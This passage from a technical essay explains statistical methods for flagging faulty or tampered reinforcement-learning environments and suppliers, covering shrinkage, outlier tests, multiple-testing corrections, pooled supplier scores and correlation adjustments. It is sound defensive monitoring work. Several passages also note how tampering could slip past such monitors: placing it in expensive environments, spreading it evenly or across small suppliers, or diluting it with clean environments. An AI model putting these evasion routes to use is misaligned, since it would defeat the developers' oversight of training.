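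A developer can be in both situations at once. The running example has 4,000 environments but only 20 suppliers, so the variance between environments can be estimated far more precisely than the variance between suppliers. If supplier averages follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for $W_j$ runs from about 0.14 to 0.77, which puts A's estimated shift anywhere from 0.06 to 0.23. Empirical Bayes would give 0.16 without accounting for this range. With five suppliers and the same variances, the interval for $W_j$ would run from 0 to 0.94. About a quarter of the time, the estimate of $\omega^2$ would be zero, and empirical Bayes would then treat all five suppliers as identical.

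A well-known dataset on coaching for the SAT, a college admission test, has this problem. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) uses it to illustrate hierarchical models. Eight schools had estimated gains between −3 and 28 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18. The most likely value for the variance between schools is zero, and using that value would give every school the same estimated gain of about 8 points. The full Bayesian analysis averages over other possible values too, and its estimates range from 5 to 11. For the school with a raw gain of 28, the estimate is 11 with a standard deviation of 8. With so few groups, however, the full Bayesian results depend noticeably on the prior for the variance.

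### Outliers and extremes

Shrinkage gives better estimates, but deciding which environments are unusual still requires a criterion. Jones and Spiegelhalter compare three from hospital monitoring. In the formulas, $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies to the left of $x$.

- **Outlier from a common mean.** This test assumes that all normal units have the same true value. The p-value is $1 - \Phi\left(\frac{y_i - \mu}{\sigma_i}\right)$.
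- **Outlier from the random-effects distribution,** which is the distribution of true values. This test allows normal units to differ, and asks whether the unit lies too far out even so. The p-value is $1 - \Phi\left(\frac{y_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}}\right)$, the same as with the additive correction for overdispersion.
- **Extreme within the distribution.** This criterion accepts that the unit belongs to the distribution and gives the probability that its true value exceeds some threshold $t$, which is $1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \hat\theta_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{w_i}}\right)$.

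Some published hospital studies set $t$ to the average, so they flagged any hospital that was probably above average. Jones and Spiegelhalter object that half of all normal hospitals are above average. With enough patients, an analyst can be almost certain that a hospital is above average even if it is only slightly above.

The table applies the criteria to three invented environments from a group with an average pass rate of 50 percent and $\tau = 0.05$ on the arcsine scale.

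| Rollouts | Observed pass rate | p-value, common mean | p-value, random effects | Chance that true rate exceeds 50% | Chance that it exceeds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 92% | 21% |
| 400 | 60% | 0.003% | 3.6% | 99.98% | 18% |
| 6,400 | 52% | 0.07% | 35% | 99.9% | about 0% |

The environment with 6,400 rollouts is ordinary, since clean environments in this group commonly differ from the average by five points, but the developer can still be 99.9 percent sure that it is above average. The environment with 25 rollouts is the strongest outlier of the three, yet it looks the least suspicious if the developer judges environments by how sure they can be that each one is above average.

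Both errors occur in real data. Jones and Spiegelhalter analysed rates of *Clostridium difficile* infection at 163 English hospital trusts, where a typical trust's weight was 0.87. The limits for "probably above or below average" were almost the same as those that ignored differences between trusts, so a great many trusts fell outside them. Among 37 New York hospitals that performed heart surgery, the typical weight was only 0.17. One hospital's mortality was low enough for either outlier test to flag it, but the comparison with the average did not.

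The random-effects test is the natural choice for flagging environments, provided that a few bad environments don't inflate the estimate of $\tau$. The probability of being extreme is useful for setting priorities if $t$ is an outside standard, such as the rate of cheating at which the developer would withdraw an environment. Jones and Spiegelhalter also warn that some software reports by default the standard error for estimating a unit's true value, $\sigma_i\sqrt{w_i}$. An outlier test needs $\tau\sqrt{w_i}$ instead, so an analyst who uses the default will unknowingly test whether a unit is above average.

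### Faults that shrinkage can hide

Suppose somebody tampered with an environment so that 30 percent of its rollouts are suspicious, but the developer has only run 16. With the earlier prior, the estimate will average 8.8 percent, the same as Y's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSteer*, a method for training a model that directs teams of AI agents, give the general formula for this bias:

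$$\mathrm{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta = \frac{\kappa(m - \theta)}{n + \kappa}$$

Here it is −21 percentage points. The developer would need 90 rollouts for the average estimate to reach 20 percent. Someone who wanted to hide tampering could therefore put it in environments that are slow or expensive to run.

An outlier test is a good safeguard because it compares the count with what the prior predicts for an environment of that size. Five suspicious rollouts out of 16 give a shrunken estimate of only 9.1 percent, but under this prior the probability of five or more is 0.05 percent. For X and Y the probabilities are 1.3 and 1.0 percent, so their counts are about equally surprising. It makes sense to use the outlier test to choose which environments to flag, and the shrunken estimates to judge how large a fault is likely to be.

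The supplier level can also hide faults, just as a null distribution fitted to one supplier's environments can. A's environments look normal when compared with their own supplier's average, and the more evenly a supplier spreads its tampering, the harder it is to detect this way. The evidence is still in the model's estimate of A's centre, but the developer has to compare that centre with the other suppliers' to see it. The next step, a supplier score, makes this comparison directly.

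A normal prior also handles rare, large faults badly because it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, however extreme the score. In the running example, the true values of the 4,000 environments have a variance of about 0.03 and the sampling variance is 1, so each observed score gets a weight of about 3 percent. Supplier B's score of 6.1 would shrink to 0.2. Winsorising the extreme scores before estimating $\tau^2$, which is right for an outlier test, would make the shrinkage even stronger.

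A mixture prior works much better. Suppose one environment in 500 is abnormal, with a true value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the rest have a true value of 0. The collection would then have about four abnormally high environments.

| Score | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, mixture prior | Chance of being abnormal, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 0.20 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |
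| 5.3 | 0.17 | 5.1 | 99.7% |
| 4.8 | 0.16 | 4.4 | 96% |
| 3.9 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The last column is one minus the local false discovery rate. For the score of 3.9, that rate was 43 percent under the earlier assumptions. Here it is 63 percent because this prior spreads the abnormal values more widely. The mixture barely shrinks the obvious faults and shrinks the ordinary fluctuations almost to zero. It does not help with supplier A, whose shift of 0.3 fits neither part of the mixture.

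A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t distribution, avoids the sharp division into normal and abnormal. When an observation $y$ with standard error $\sigma$ is far from the prior's centre $\mu$, a t prior with $\nu$ degrees of freedom pulls the estimate toward the centre by only about $(\nu+1)\sigma^2/(y-\mu)$, so the pull weakens as the gap grows. With four degrees of freedom, the estimate for an observation ten standard errors from the centre moves by about half a standard error. A normal prior with a weight of 0.5 would move it by five standard errors.

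*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by giving each unit its own multiplier on the prior variance. At Meta, where the researchers work, teams choose product changes by experiment, and the changes that look best usually owe part of their apparent effect to luck. The researchers compared estimates from 167 experiments with the results of repeat experiments. The average error was 12 percent lower with a plain normal prior than with raw estimates, and 21 percent lower with the adjustable one. In simulations, the plain prior did best when its assumptions were true, but the adjustable one did better when they weren't. Because the comparison used typical error, we can't tell from it how well either prior preserves a rare, very large effect.

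### Whether shrinkage replaces corrections for multiple testing

Gelman and colleagues argue that a good hierarchical model usually makes separate corrections unnecessary. Bonferroni leaves each estimate where it is and widens the interval around it. A hierarchical model moves the estimates towards each other, and they converge faster than their uncertainty shrinks. For a comparison between two units with equal sampling variance, the z-score falls by a factor of

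$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}} = \sqrt{w}$$

The correction is stronger when the true differences between units are smaller. In 1,000 simulations based on the eight schools, with true effects that varied by only 5 points, 7 percent of ordinary comparisons were statistically significant, and only 63 percent of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5 percent were significant, and 89 percent of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47 percent of simulations with the ordinary method and in 5 percent with the hierarchical model.

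In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) repeated the exercise with a million effects whose standard deviation was half the sampling error. Ordinary 95 percent intervals excluded zero 73,774 times. Those estimates averaged 2.45 in size, while the true effects averaged 0.56. Bayesian intervals excluded zero only 62 times, and in those cases the estimates averaged 0.95 and the true effects 0.97.

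Picking out the most striking results doesn't spoil the Bayesian estimates either. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's explanation that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it can't depend on why someone chose to look at it. Mudd and colleagues give a short proof. Keeping only environments with data in some set multiplies the joint distribution of true values and data by a factor that depends only on the data, and this factor cancels when one calculates the distribution of the true value given the data. The proof requires each selected environment's true value to be a fresh draw from the prior. If the developer tests one environment many times and keeps only the worst results, the estimate needs an adjustment.

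The case also depends on having the right prior. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports Dawid's own view that when selection leads a Bayesian astray, the fault lies in a badly specified prior. In the running example, flagging everything that is at least 90 percent likely to be abnormal under the mixture prior sets the threshold at a score of about 4.6 and catches three of B's environments, without any further correction. If the developer instead assumed that half of all environments were abnormal, perhaps thinking this neutral, the threshold would fall to about 2.8. About nine of the 14 or so flags on high scores would then be false, although each would have a calculated probability of at least 90 percent of being right. In this method, the prior rate of one in 500 provides the correction for 4,000 tests, so the developer has to estimate it well.

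Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested whether pooling reduces false findings, using 201,600 simulated datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups. Stronger pooling reduced false findings but also made the model miss more real differences. When groups had even slightly unequal amounts of data, the chance of at least one false finding could exceed the intended level unless pooling was strong. This is relevant to monitoring environments, which nearly always have unequal numbers of rollouts.

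Part of the disagreement is about goals. Gelman and colleagues care little about false positives because they doubt that any two schools or states have exactly the same true value. They worry more about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. That argument is weaker for tampering, since somebody either altered the grader or did not. Gelman and colleagues also concede that controlling the false discovery rate may make particular sense in fields like genetics, where there are a few real effects among a vast number of zeros. A collection of environments is much closer to that than to eight schools. Jones and Spiegelhalter say that multiplicity can be ignored when only describing rates, but that anyone who uses p-values to pick out unusual units should still control the error rate. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) records Gelman's later remark that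 he was spending "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons", though his concern there was largely with researchers whose choice of analysis depends on the data.

It is safer for a developer to keep using Benjamini–Hochberg or a carefully fitted local false discovery rate to decide what to flag. Shrinkage can then correct the exaggerated estimates for the flagged items.

### Shrinkage inside training

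Reinforcement learning already uses shrunken pass rates, for a different purpose. The group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward, called the baseline, is noisy when the group is small. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull it towards the average of all tasks in the batch. The weight on the batch average is

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v + s}$$

where $v$ is the sampling variance of a task's average reward and $s$ is the variance of true pass rates between tasks. This is one minus the weight $w$ above.

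Suppose the model passes one of four rollouts on a task, and the batch average is 50 percent. If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, then $s = 0.09$ and $v = 0.04$, so $\lambda$ is 0.31 and the baseline moves from 0.25 to 0.33. (The actual method leaves out the reward that it is about to adjust and makes a small correction for the number of tasks.)

In the researchers' experiments, training with shrinkage gave accuracy 2.3 to 5.5 percent higher on mathematics benchmarks and 4.8 to 15.2 percent higher on logic puzzles than the same training without it. Shrinkage also reduced the random variation in the training updates by 11 to 67 percent. With a small model on school mathematics problems, the shrunken baseline beat five alternatives with two, four and eight rollouts per task. The weight on the batch average fell as the number of rollouts rose, as expected from the formula.

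EvoSteer uses three levels: all tasks, the task's category and the task itself. Leaving aside an optional prior that can come with a task, the estimates are

$$m_c = \frac{S_c + 2m_g}{N_c + 2}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{S + 0.5\,m_c}{N + 0.5}$$

where $m_g$ is the overall average reward, $S_c$ and $N_c$ are the category's total reward and number of rollouts, and $S$ and $N$ are the task's, without the rollout being scored. If the overall average is 40 percent, the category has 30 successes in 50 and the task has one in two, the category estimate is 59 percent and the task estimate is 52 percent. The prior counts for only half a rollout at the task level, so the task's own record soon dominates.

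Zhang and colleagues report that their estimate of a task's difficulty, computed before a rollout starts, ranked a random success above a random failure 81 percent of the time. The average for the type of task did so 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replacing the measured estimate with a learned number lowered performance by 6.59 points on the benchmarks that supplied the training tasks. That experiment removed the whole estimate, though, so we can't tell from it how much the shrinkage contributed.

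Neither paper tested whether these estimates could detect faulty environments, and good training results don't show that they can. Zeng and colleagues can accept a biased baseline because it is independent of the reward it adjusts, so the training update remains correct on average. That independence doesn't protect a monitor, which could miss a fault if it estimated 9 percent when the true value was 30 percent. Both baselines also follow the grader's reward, so if an environment leaked its answers, its baseline would rise along with its pass rate.

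## Combining one supplier's environments into a single score

A supplier score is one number that summarizes the evidence from all of a supplier's environments. In the running example, it should flag both A, which has a small shift in every environment, and B, which has four strong anomalies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that A's scores average exactly 0.3 and that the scores of B's clean environments average exactly 0. Assume also, for now, that environments from one supplier are independent of each other, an assumption that matters more than the choice of formula.

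### Five pooling rules

Stouffer's rule adds up the scores. The sum of $n$ independent clean scores has variance $n$, so dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a new z-score:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i z_i$$

A's scores add up to 60, so its supplier score is $60/\sqrt{200} = 4.24$, although no single environment stands out. B's four abnormal scores add up to 20.1, which gives a supplier score of only 1.42.

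Fisher's method adds up logarithms of p-values:

$$F = -2\sum_i \ln p_i$$

*Multiple testing* (2026) gives a short proof that, for a clean environment, $-2\ln p$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so for $n$ clean environments $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. For 200 clean environments, $F$ averages 400 with a standard deviation of 28. Supplier A's $F$ is about 519 and supplier B's is about 516. B's four abnormal environments contribute 124 of that, whereas four clean ones would contribute about 8.

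The third rule uses only the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of environments:

$$p_{\text{supplier}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^n \approx n\,p_{\min}$$

For B this is about 0.0000001. A's highest score is typically around 3.0, which gives an unremarkable 0.24.

Higher criticism comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey, which Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist is proud of 11 significant results at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that 250 tests should produce 12.5 by chance. Tukey proposed to measure the excess over the expected number in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin compute it at every cut-off and take the largest value:

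$$HC = \max_{i \le n/2} \frac{\sqrt n\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1 - p_{(i)})}}$$

For A, the excess peaks near a score of 0.5, where about 84 environments lie above the cut-off instead of the expected 62, and $HC$ is about 3.4. For B, $HC$ is about 3,070, almost entirely because of the one environment at 6.1. A clean supplier's $HC$ exceeds a large value $t$ with a probability of about $1/t^2$, so B's p-value is again about 0.0000001. Because the smallest p-values dominate the statistic, Donoho and Jin suggest a second version that leaves out p-values below $1/n$, which gives 3.4 for A and about 4 for B. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the critical values, which barely change with the number of tests. At the 5 percent level, they are about 4.8 for the first version and 3.2 for the second.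 B is therefore significant under both versions and A only under the second, where both suppliers are only slightly above the critical value.

The last rule averages the environments' e-values, the betting scores from repeated testing. With a bet on a shift of 4, B's average is about 69,000, equivalent to a p-value of at most 0.000014. With a bet on a shift of 0.3, the best bet for A, A's average is 1.09, which is almost no evidence.

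| Rule | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 4.24 (p = 0.00001) | 1.42 (p = 0.08) |
| Fisher | 519 (p = 0.00005) | 516 (p = 0.00008) |
| Smallest p-value, corrected | p = 0.24 | p = 0.0000001 |
| Higher criticism, all p-values | 3.4 (not significant) | 3,070 (p = 0.0000001) |
| Averaged e-values | 1.09 | 69,000 |

### Why no rule is best for both suppliers

When both hypotheses are fully specified, the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a faulty supplier has a share $\varepsilon$ of affected environments, each with its score shifted by $\delta$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a sum with one term per environment:

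$$\sum_i \ln\left(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\, e^{\delta z_i - \delta^2/2}\right)$$

If the fault affects every environment, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and each term is linear in $z_i$. Only the sum of the scores matters, so Stouffer's rule is optimal. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 percent and $\delta$ is 5, the term is about −0.02 for any ordinary score and +7.6 for a score of 4.8, so the best test depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring environments. No single formula is optimal in both cases, because the first needs a linear term and the second needs one that stays flat for ordinary scores and rises steeply for high ones.

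Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, work out which pattern suits each standard rule. Stouffer's is best for a common shift in normal scores. Fisher's is best when the p-values follow a beta distribution concentrated near zero. Taking the smallest p-value is optimal only in a contrived case, and they consider it very difficult to justify in practice. Supplier B is still a reason to keep the smallest-p-value rule, since a rule can work very well without being strictly optimal.

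Fisher's method looks like a good compromise here because it flags both suppliers. It also does best on a third invented pattern, in which 20 of 200 environments have a shift of 2. The p-value for that pattern is about 0.00002 with Fisher, 0.002 with Stouffer and 0.01 with the corrected smallest p-value. But if B's only fault were the environment at 4.8, Fisher's total would be about 426, which a clean supplier exceeds 18 percent of the time. The corrected smallest p-value would still be 0.0002.

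Simulations in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017) show the same pattern. When combining ten tests, Fisher's method did slightly better than the paper's all-purpose test if many of the ten had a real effect, but it had low power if few did. Stouffer's rule was competitive only when most of the ten had a real effect.

Higher criticism is meant for faults that are too rare to change a sum much and too weak to stand out individually. Among $n$ environments, one whose score shifts by $\delta$ adds $\delta/\sqrt n$ to Stouffer's score, so moderate shifts in fewer than about $\sqrt n$ environments tend to go undetected. In their 2004 simulation, Donoho and Jin shifted 1,000 of a million scores by about 2, which gives a Stouffer's score of only about 2. However, about 57 scores should exceed 4, compared with 32 if none were shifted, an excess of more than four standard deviations.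 With 200 environments, higher criticism can detect few faults that both Fisher's method and the smallest p-value would miss. It would be more useful to a developer that individually scored hundreds of thousands of tasks from one supplier.

For a supplier of this size, it is probably best to report both Stouffer's score and the corrected smallest p-value. An inspector could not tell from a Fisher score alone whether to examine four environments or look for a fault common to all 200.

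### What correlation does to a sum

Whatever one supplier's environments have in common can make their scores rise and fall together. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the sum is then the $n$ individual variances plus $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i z_i\right) = n + n(n-1)\rho = n\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Stouffer's score has to be divided by the square root of the factor in brackets, known as the variance inflation factor:

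$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

| Correlation between environments | Standard deviation of a clean supplier's unadjusted score | A's adjusted score | p-value | Equivalent number of independent environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 | 3.87 | 0.00005 | 167 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 67 |
| 0.05 | 3.31 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 18 |

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice between any two environments, but it matters here because 200 environments form 19,900 pairs. At a correlation of 0.05, a Stouffer test that ignores this correlation wrongly flags 31 percent of clean suppliers instead of the intended 5 percent.

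There is another way to see where this correlation comes from. Suppose that honest suppliers differ slightly, so that each clean environment's score is the sum of an offset $u_j$ that its supplier's environments all share and a part $e_{ij}$ of its own:

$$z_{ij} = u_j + e_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_j) = \omega^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_{ij}) = 1 - \omega^2$$

Two environments from the same supplier have only $u_j$ in common, so their covariance is $\omega^2$. Their variances are 1, so this is also their correlation, and $\rho = \omega^2$. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore the same thing as honest suppliers whose true averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.22. A's average of 0.3 has to be judged against that spread plus the sampling error:

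$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.01 + 0.99/200}} = 2.45$$

This is the supplier level of the hierarchical model, applied only to clean suppliers. Extra environments reduce only the second term under the root, so however many A delivers, its score can't exceed $0.3/0.1 = 3$ at a correlation of 0.01, or 1.34 at 0.05.

With 400 rollouts and a pass rate near 50 percent, one standard deviation of sampling error is 2.5 percentage points, so an offset of 0.1 standard deviations is a quarter of a point. If clean environments also differ from each other by about five points, as in the earlier overdispersion example, the same offset is a little over half a point. Honest companies with different staff and habits are unlikely to match each other more closely than that, so A's score of 4.24 is weaker evidence than it appears.

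Geneticists face the same problem when they test whether a group of related genes stands out as a whole. In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) took 202 real datasets and shuffled the sample labels 10,000 times, so that every discovery was false. A common test that assumes the genes are independent should have produced a discovery in at most 5 percent of the shuffles, but it often did so in more than 50 percent, and for some datasets in more than 80 percent. They add that people often mistook correlation within a group for confirmation of the result. An inspector could make the same mistake on seeing that many of one supplier's environments score slightly high.

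Correlation affects other pooling rules to different degrees. *Multiple testing* warns that Fisher's method tends to give too many false alarms under positive correlation. Replacing scores by ranks doesn't help, since *A statistical framework for testing functional categories in microarray data* (2008) derives a similar inflation for a rank test. The corrected smallest p-value stays valid, but Chakraborty (2025) proves in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* that it becomes too cautious unless very small p-values occur independently of each other. The harmonic mean of the p-values, $n/\sum_i (1/p_i)$, has the right error rate at stringent levels whatever the dependence. It is about 0.0000001 for B, the same as the corrected smallest p-value, but about 0.1 for A, so it doesn't help with A.

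The average of the e-values also stays valid under any dependence between environments. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) proves that no other rule that treats all environments alike and has this property can produce stronger evidence. A's average is 1.09, so pooling its e-values can't produce real evidence without an assumption about how the environments depend on each other.

B's result depends on a different assumption, that the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (Yang and Xue, 2026) shows that an inaccurate tail can make a pooled p-value badly wrong even if all the tests are independent. If clean scores followed a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, a score of 6.1 would have a p-value of about 0.00006, and B's corrected p-value would be about 1 percent.

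### Estimating the correlation with only 20 suppliers

Randomly reassigning environments to suppliers many times and counting how often a group of 200 scores as high as A doesn't work. The random groups mix environments from all the suppliers, which removes the correlation the developer wants to allow for. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found that the equivalent method in genetics, shuffling genes between groups, is extremely sensitive to correlation.

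Gatti and colleagues addressed this by shuffling whole samples, which keeps the correlation between genes intact. Wu and Smyth's method, Camera, instead estimates the average correlation within a group from the residuals of a regression, according to *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)*. A developer could imitate this by scoring every environment in several rounds of fresh rollouts, subtracting each environment's own average, and checking whether the remainders for one supplier's environments rise and fall together. That would reveal shared changes, such as the effect of a judge update on one supplier's template. Subtracting the averages would also remove any permanent offset, so this check would miss the main worry with A, which is permanent offsets between honest suppliers.

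Only a comparison between suppliers can measure those. If the other 19 suppliers have the same number of environments as A, their Stouffer scores vary by exactly the amount that the correlation produces. The developer can therefore skip the correlation and use their mean $\bar S$ and standard deviation $s$ directly:

$$t = \frac{S_A - \bar S}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/19}}$$

If the other scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, $t$ is 4.1. Under a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0003, roughly 30 times larger than the 0.00001 obtained by assuming independence. If the standard deviation is instead 1.73, as it would be at a correlation of 0.01, $t$ is 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.014. The formula leaves A out of the standard deviation because including it would raise a value of 1 to 1.36 and reduce A's score to about 3.0. Two faulty suppliers could still mask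 each other, so it is worth checking the result with a measure of spread that extreme scores don't affect.

Nineteen suppliers give only a rough estimate of the correlation. Even if their scores varied exactly as independence predicts, a 95 percent interval would include correlations of up to 0.006, at which A's score falls to 2.9. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* shows how much a result can depend on such estimates. In one of its datasets, a correlation of 0.02 meant that 611 transcripts held only as much information as about 46 independent ones. In another, an estimate of 0.185 meant that 1,538 transcripts held only as much as about five, but that estimate had only 23 degrees of freedom and may have been too high.

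When the data can't determine the correlation, the developer can fix a value in advance. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, the manual of a genetics software package, suggests a preset correlation of 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and useful rankings. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* runs its tests with preset correlations of 0.01 and 0.05, and for some datasets with estimated correlations as well. A developer who used both preset values for supplier A would report scores of 2.45 and 1.28, so readers could see how much the score depends on the assumed correlation.

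A comparison with other suppliers also protects against errors that affect everyone. *MAGMA*, a method for analysing groups of genes, distinguishes "self-contained" tests, which compare a group with zero, from "competitive" tests, which compare it with everything outside the group. If an update to the judge model raised every score by 0.3, every clean supplier would average a Stouffer score of 4.24 in a self-contained test. Camera is competitive. In the form given by *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods*, and with $m$ of the $N$ environments coming from the supplier, its statistic is

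$$T = \frac{\bar z_{\text{supplier}} - \bar z_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{pool}}\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m} + \dfrac{1}{N - m}}}$$

where $s_{\text{pool}}$ is the standard deviation of the individual scores. For A this is 4.0 without correlation and 2.4 at 0.01, so the comparison with 3,800 other environments costs little.

### Weighting environments that share a template

Correlation is rarely the same for all pairs. Spiegelhalter and colleagues faced this when they combined up to 154 indicators for one hospital trust, many of which measured nearly the same thing. If $C$ is the matrix of correlations and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones, the most powerful test for a shift common to all scores is

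$$D = \frac{\mathbf 1^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf z}{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf 1}}$$

Their software couldn't invert such large matrices, so they used a weighted sum that gives less weight to scores that are highly correlated with others:

$$Z_{\text{agg}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j c_{ij}}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between scores $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero. The first attempt used a plain average with a corrected variance, but the independent scores then had little influence.

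Suppose that 150 of A's environments come from one template and have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, while the other 50 are independent. With equal weights, A's score is 0.88. With the weighted sum, each template environment gets a weight of 1/30.8, each independent one gets a weight of 1, and the score rises to 2.22. In this case, the optimal test uses the same weights. The 50 independent environments alone would score 2.12, so the 150 template environments add only 0.10.

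These weights are right if the template's peculiarities are harmless, but they would also hide a fault in the template, because the fault would affect exactly the environments that are given less weight. A developer using the weights should therefore also score each template as its own unit and compare it with other templates for the same type of task. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also suggest capping each score at 3 in either direction, so that one indicator can't dominate the sum. The cap would cut B's Stouffer score from 1.42 to 0.85, which is another reason to report the smallest p-value separately.

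### A hidden state for each supplier

A Bayesian version of the supplier score gives the probability that a supplier is compromised. Each supplier has a hidden state, sound or compromised. If it is sound, all its environments are clean. If it is compromised, each environment is affected with probability $\varepsilon$, and an affected environment's likelihood ratio is $L_i = e^{\delta z_i - \delta^2/2}$. This is the mixture that Donoho and Jin used. For independent environments the supplier's likelihood ratio is

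$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1 - \varepsilon) + \varepsilon L_i\right]$$

"Compromised" here includes innocent defects that affect many environments.

For supplier A, take $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. The logarithm of $\Lambda$ is $0.3 \times 60 - 200 \times 0.045 = 9$, so $\Lambda$ is $e^9$, or about 8,100. Suppose that, before seeing the scores, the developer thought one supplier in 100 was compromised. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by $\Lambda$ gives odds of about 82 to 1, a 99 percent probability that supplier A is compromised. With a prior of one in 1,000, the probability is 89 percent.

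The settings have to suit the fault. With A's settings, B's ratio is about 0.05, which counts as evidence that B is sound. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 5$, B's ratio exceeds ten trillion, while A's is about 0.03. The developer can average the ratios from both settings, and the average is always at least half the larger ratio. A then ends up at 98 percent, and B remains a near certainty as long as the bell curve holds in the tail. The average comes close to a single score for both patterns, but only because the developer listed them beforehand.

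If the environments are independent, a sound supplier reaches a ratio of 100 at most 1 percent of the time, whatever the prior. Multiplying out the product gives a weighted average over all subsets of environments, in which each subset contributes the product of its likelihood ratios. Vovk and Wang show that such averages are e-values under independence, which implies the 1 percent limit.

Correlation undoes most of this for supplier A. If all pairs of environments have correlation $\rho$, and a compromised supplier's scores all shift by $\delta$, the formula for correlated normal scores becomes

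$$\ln\Lambda = \frac{\delta\sum_i z_i - n\delta^2/2}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The inflation factor divides the whole exponent, so a modest correction to Stouffer's score becomes an enormous correction to the likelihood ratio.

| Correlation | $\ln\Lambda$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is compromised, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8,100 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2% |

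If the correlation is uncertain, the correct method is to average the probability of the data over the possible correlations, separately for a sound and a compromised supplier, and then divide the compromised average by the sound one. If the three correlations are equally plausible in advance, the resulting likelihood ratio is only about 13, because a high correlation explains A's scores well without any fault. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead would give about 2,700.

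The case against A depends largely on how similar the honest suppliers are to one another, so data from the other suppliers can restore much of the evidence. If the 18 clean suppliers' scores vary exactly as independence predicts, a correlation of 0.01 becomes about 50 times less plausible than zero, and 0.05 is effectively ruled out. A's ratio then recovers to roughly 1,500, and the probability that A is compromised recovers to about 94 percent.

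### Large and small suppliers

Real suppliers differ widely in size. The table gives the Stouffer score of a supplier whose environments average 0.3.

| Environments | No correlation | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Without an allowance for correlation, the largest suppliers would get high scores from shifts too small to matter, since an average of 0.07 is enough to give 2,000 environments a score of 3. With the allowance, additional environments soon stop making a shift easier to detect. Small suppliers are hard to judge either way, so someone could spread weak tampering across many small companies. A large supplier could also dilute its faults. If A delivered another 600 clean environments, its unadjusted score would fall from 4.24 to 2.12 even though the original 200 had not changed.

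When suppliers differ in size, their unadjusted scores have different spreads, so the developer needs to adjust them before comparing one supplier with the 19 others. They can estimate $\rho$ from the suppliers' average scores, allowing for the sampling error of each, and then apply the inflation factor for each supplier's size.

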